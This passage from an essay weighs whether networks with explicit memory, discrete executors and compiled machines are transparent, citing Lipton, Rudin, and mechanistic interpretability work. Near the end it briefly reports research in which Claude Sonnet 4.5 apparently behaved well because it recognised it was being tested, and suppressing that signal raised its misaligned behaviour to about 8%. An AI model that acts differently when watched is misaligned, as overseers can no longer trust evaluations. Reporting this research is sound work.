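Coconut and CODI have no such layout, but both learned from worked solutions in ordinary notation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this training may be why the models' vectors are so easy to decode, and that the same decoding methods may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors from the start.

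## Arguments for and against calling these systems transparent

People who disagree about whether a network is transparent may mean different things by the word. Lipton separates three senses in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can understand the whole model well enough to work through its calculation, and decomposable if a person can understand its separate components. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Some later work, such as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), uses this last term to mean understanding the procedure by which a model produces its output. A compiled machine has such a procedure but is not trained, so only the later definition can apply to it.

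With Lipton's senses, three kinds of machine compare like this:

| | Can a person simulate it? | Can a person understand its parts? | Can a person rely on its training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with soft memory | No | The addressing rules, but not the controller or the stored vectors | No, because results vary between runs |
| Discrete executor | Yes, on small inputs | The states and transitions | No, but testing every transition makes this unnecessary |
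| Compiled machine | Yes, for small programs and inputs | Yes, with the compiler's labels | There is no training, so the auditor relies on the compiler |

A reader can work through the earlier four-node shortest-path search with a pencil. By contrast, a single lookup in the Neural Turing Machine's copying network requires comparing a key with 128 vectors, in addition to the controller's calculations. But someone who simulates a discrete executor by hand uses its transition table, not its weights, so the simulation is only as reliable as the check that the table matches the weights.

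*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) sets a stricter standard for the middle column by requiring that people understand every part without additional tools. The DNC fails because people need a trained classifier to read its cells. Even a compiled machine passes only if the compiler's labels don't count as a tool.

### The case for building in readable structure

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues for models that are interpretable from the start, and calls it a myth that they must be less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how explaining a model after it is built can mislead. COMPAS is a proprietary formula that influences bail, sentencing and parole decisions in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with another model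 in which race was important, and wrongly assumed that race was also important to COMPAS. According to Rudin and colleagues, COMPAS seems no more accurate than a decision tree with a couple of variables.

Reading a log of memory addresses avoids ProPublica's mistake because the addresses are part of the calculation, not a second model fitted to it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call this property "nativeness" in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Explicit memory provides it only in part, because the classifier that decodes a DNC's cells is a second model, and so is a hint decoder whose output the network never uses.

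Rudin's argument also applies less well to algorithmic tasks. Rudin and colleagues exclude the calculation of deterministic functions, such as sorting, and say that interpretability is probably unnecessary when people can verify a decision afterwards, as they can by checking that a list is in order. The argument matters most for controllers whose decisions nobody can easily check, but most evidence about explicit memory comes from tasks where checking is easy.

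Readable steps also help people locate faults. Silva (2026), in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, trained a machine that chooses among eight fixed operations and writes each result to one register. A mask prevents the instruction from changing any other register. If the machine is supposed to add registers 1 and 2 and store the result in register 3, an auditor can compare register 3 with a reference run and find the first step where they differ. Silva points out that a network without the mask could spread small corrections over all its registers. This might improve its final answer, but the auditor could no longer tell where an error began.

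Readable states can also expose faults that don't show in the answer. Suppose a machine looks for the smallest number in 7, 3, 9, 2, and it reports a running minimum of 7, 3, 9, 2 instead of 7, 3, 3, 2. The machine would pass an output test because its final answer is right. But the loop invariant fails at the third item, because 9 is not the smallest of 7, 3 and 9. This check tests only the reported minimum, so the argument for transparency still needs evidence that the reported state determines the answer.

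Finally, readable structure can leave the auditor with a smaller object to verify. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews ways to prove properties of trained networks, including one that certifies that part of a network agrees with the whole over a region of inputs. These methods currently work only on small models because proofs are hard to scale. A table with six states is far easier to verify, but someone still has to show that it matches the network. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova can do this by testing every transition, while Papazov and colleagues still need unproved assumptions.

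### Labels chosen by the designer

The people who design a system choose the names in its log, and the parts may not do what the names suggest. Two of Silva's eight operations, AND and MUL, both multiply the values in the registers, which are numbers between 0 and 1. On exact 0s and 1s, multiplication gives the same result as logical AND, but on 0.5 and 0.4 both operations return 0.2. A log that distinguishes AND from MUL therefore records a difference that has no effect on the registers.

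Silva acknowledges this and explains that in the main tests the controller receives the name of the required operation. Its choices in those tests therefore show only that it can follow an instruction. In a separate test, Silva hid the names to see whether the controller could work out which operation a problem needs, and found clear limits.

Learned labels are harder to check than fixed operations. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. An explanation could correctly predict what happens when someone turns this concept up or down, even though the label "sports" is incomplete. Forcing concepts to be 0 or 1 reduces this leakage of extra information but does not remove it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Some designs add unlabelled channels for whatever the concepts miss, but *Leakage and Interpretability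 in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that a model may rely on these channels so much that it bypasses the labelled concepts.

Defenders can reply that people can test labels by reading the code of a fixed operation, or by swapping a state between runs and checking whether the network behaves as the label implies. In a discrete executor with a fully checked transition table, the names hardly matter. If someone renamed "reached" to "blue" in the shortest-path table, the proof would still hold, because it uses only the state's role in the table.

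This reply works for states that belong to an algorithm, such as a loop index, but not for labels that refer to the outside world, such as the car's "pedestrian" signal in the earlier example.

### Traces too long to read

The longest additions that Papazov and colleagues tested take about 50 million steps. Each step is easy to understand, but reading them all at one per second would take 19 months without a break. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the similar point that a person can't work out a model's decision from a very large number of rules, even if every rule is simple.

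An auditor can have a computer read the log of a program's steps. For a program that finds the minimum of a list, a checker would confirm at each step that the index has risen by 1 and that the new minimum is the smaller of the old one and the next item. At a million lines per second, it would check 50 million lines in 50 seconds. The auditor then has to trust only the checker, which is a few lines of code.

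If the log starts from the right input, every step follows the rule, and the machine outputs the last logged minimum, then the answer for that run is correct, whether the network used the logged values or produced them in some other way. The auditor needs to know the hidden causes only to predict the next run.

The reply depends on having a rule for judging whether a step is right. No such rule exists when a language model chooses the more negative of two reviews, so a checker would need another model to judge the choice. A checker also doesn't explain the method as a whole. An invariant can help explain it, but someone has to find the invariant first.

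### The need for a specification

An auditor can't decide whether a machine is correct without a statement of what it should do. For sorting, one sentence is enough: the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Nobody can write a similar sentence for a good summary of a report, so an auditor couldn't judge from readable memory cells alone whether a system had summarised a report well.

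Even checking arithmetic can require choosing a specification. One version of Silva's machine rounds each result to one of 256 levels, so 0.5 × 0.3 becomes 38/255, or about 0.149. In the same run, the machine's registers match a reference that rounds the same way but drift slightly from one that uses exact arithmetic.

Defenders of these systems reply that a partial specification may be enough. *Safe-SDL* (2026) discusses laboratories in which an AI system chooses experiments and machines carry them out. It concentrates formal verification on critical parts, such as the emergency shutdown, and says the guarantees are strongest for components with limited complexity and clear interfaces. Engineers can prove that a shutdown works without defining what makes an experiment good. Similarly, the auditor of a machine with hard addresses might prove that it never writes outside cells 5 and 6, without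 knowing what it is calculating. With a soft write head, this proof would fail if even a little weight fell on another cell.

A partial specification leaves everything else open. A program that returns 1, 1, 1, 1 for every list produces output in ascending order, but it doesn't sort the list. The reply succeeds when people can define the harm using things the system records exactly, such as addresses, module calls or amounts of money. If the rule is about pedestrians, the guarantee again depends on a learned component recognising them.

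*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a complete guarantee under specified assumptions, and suggests applying it to AI-written code and to the software around a model. It also says that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

### Algorithms people already know

The strongest guarantees are for machines, such as Leon's, whose algorithm someone knew beforehand, and in those cases people could usually run the original program instead. One reply is that a network can learn from actions alone, as the controllers of Papazov and colleagues did. This only slightly reduces the prior knowledge that training needs, because the training data and the proofs still relied on a hand-written expert.

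People often know what a correct answer looks like without knowing a good way to find it. Checking that a route is shorter than 100 kilometres takes one addition per road, while finding such a route may take a long search. Mohsenvand's layer for questions about ancestors comes closest to using this difference, because it learned from answers alone.

Readable methods would be most valuable if training found an algorithm that people did not know, but there is little evidence that the method would stay readable. When training found a faster method for one of Bunel and colleagues' compiled programs, that method was not readable. This is only one case, and a machine with enforced discrete states might have stayed readable, perhaps because it would not have found the faster method.

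### What the constraints cost

Rudin and colleagues describe the design of an interpretable model as a minimisation problem:

average loss + C × interpretability penalty

The model must also obey any fixed constraints, such as a limit on its form. When accuracy and simplicity conflict, a larger C makes training give up more accuracy for a simpler model. Rudin and colleagues think the two often don't conflict, because many different models can have almost the same error. The larger this group of models, the more likely it is to include one that people can understand. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model can be computationally hard.

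The constraints on discrete executors exclude methods that work only at the training size, so they can improve accuracy on larger inputs. But far fewer networks work at every size than at one size, and training may need help to find one, as with Discrete Neural Insertion Sort. Some constraints, such as the limit of one message per node, also exclude correct methods.

The most ambitious recent claim that interpretability is cheap comes from Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs and have an interest in the result. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of named concepts just before its output. The score for each possible token is a sum:

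score = contributions of the named concepts + remainder

For example, a score of 5 might consist of 3 from "cooking", 1 from "formal tone" and 1 from the remainder. In tests across a thousandfold range of computing power, adding this layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

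This is good evidence that a large model can have a readable layer, but it reveals little about the drawbacks of making a model's steps readable. The named concepts show which topics contributed to a word, but an ordinary transformer calculates those concepts. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model. Using hard addresses or discrete states throughout a language model would constrain it much more, and the drawbacks might be very different.

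### Analysing ordinary networks after training

A rival approach, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out what ordinary networks have learned without changing their architecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this is possible because trained networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that explanations added after training only approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to how it reasons. This objection applies to separate explanatory models like ProPublica's, but is weaker against methods that analyse the network's own weights.

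Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ UVᵀ

In each piece, V determines which input pattern the piece responds to, and U determines what it adds to the output. Suppose a matrix multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 2. It can be split into two pieces, one for each input. On the input (5, 0), the second piece contributes nothing, so removing it does not change the result. The method looks for pieces such that only a few are needed on any given input.

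Hidden cancellations could spoil such a description. If one supposedly unnecessary piece adds 4 and another subtracts 4, removing both does no harm, but removing only one changes the result. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for the combinations of removals that do the most damage, and train the pieces to withstand them. Unlike a picture of memory addresses, this tests whether the description leaves out anything important. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to manually edit the part of the model that predicts emotions.

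The method has not yet been scaled to large models. As of July 2026, this four-layer transformer was still the largest model decomposed this way over its full training data, according to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026). That study looks only for the pieces that a network uses on chosen kinds of text, such as CSS code for web pages. This should make the task easier, but it leaves the rest of the network unexplained.

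How readable a network is may depend as much on what it has learned as on its architecture, which would weaken the case for explicit memory. Huang and colleagues tried to decompile transformers into programs, and their success depended on whether the transformer worked on longer inputs. They also point out that a program covers inputs of different lengths, while the usual diagram of a network's important connections covers only one length or type of input.

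Researchers in this programme disagree about how much they can hope to understand. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, which still seemed far out of reach, and now preferred partial methods that solve a particular problem. Its example is a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model could often tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found this problem without a full account of the network, by suppressing the model's internal signal that it was being tested, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%.

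Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the larger goal of full understanding in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, and partial methods to adding print statements one at a time. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.

One commenter replied that answering even one question perfectly would require proof that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. Networks with explicit memory have the same problem unless something like a discrete bottleneck restricts their activations. Gao's own approach also builds in a restriction, because the simplest circuits came from new models that the researchers had trained to have sparse connections rather than from existing networks.
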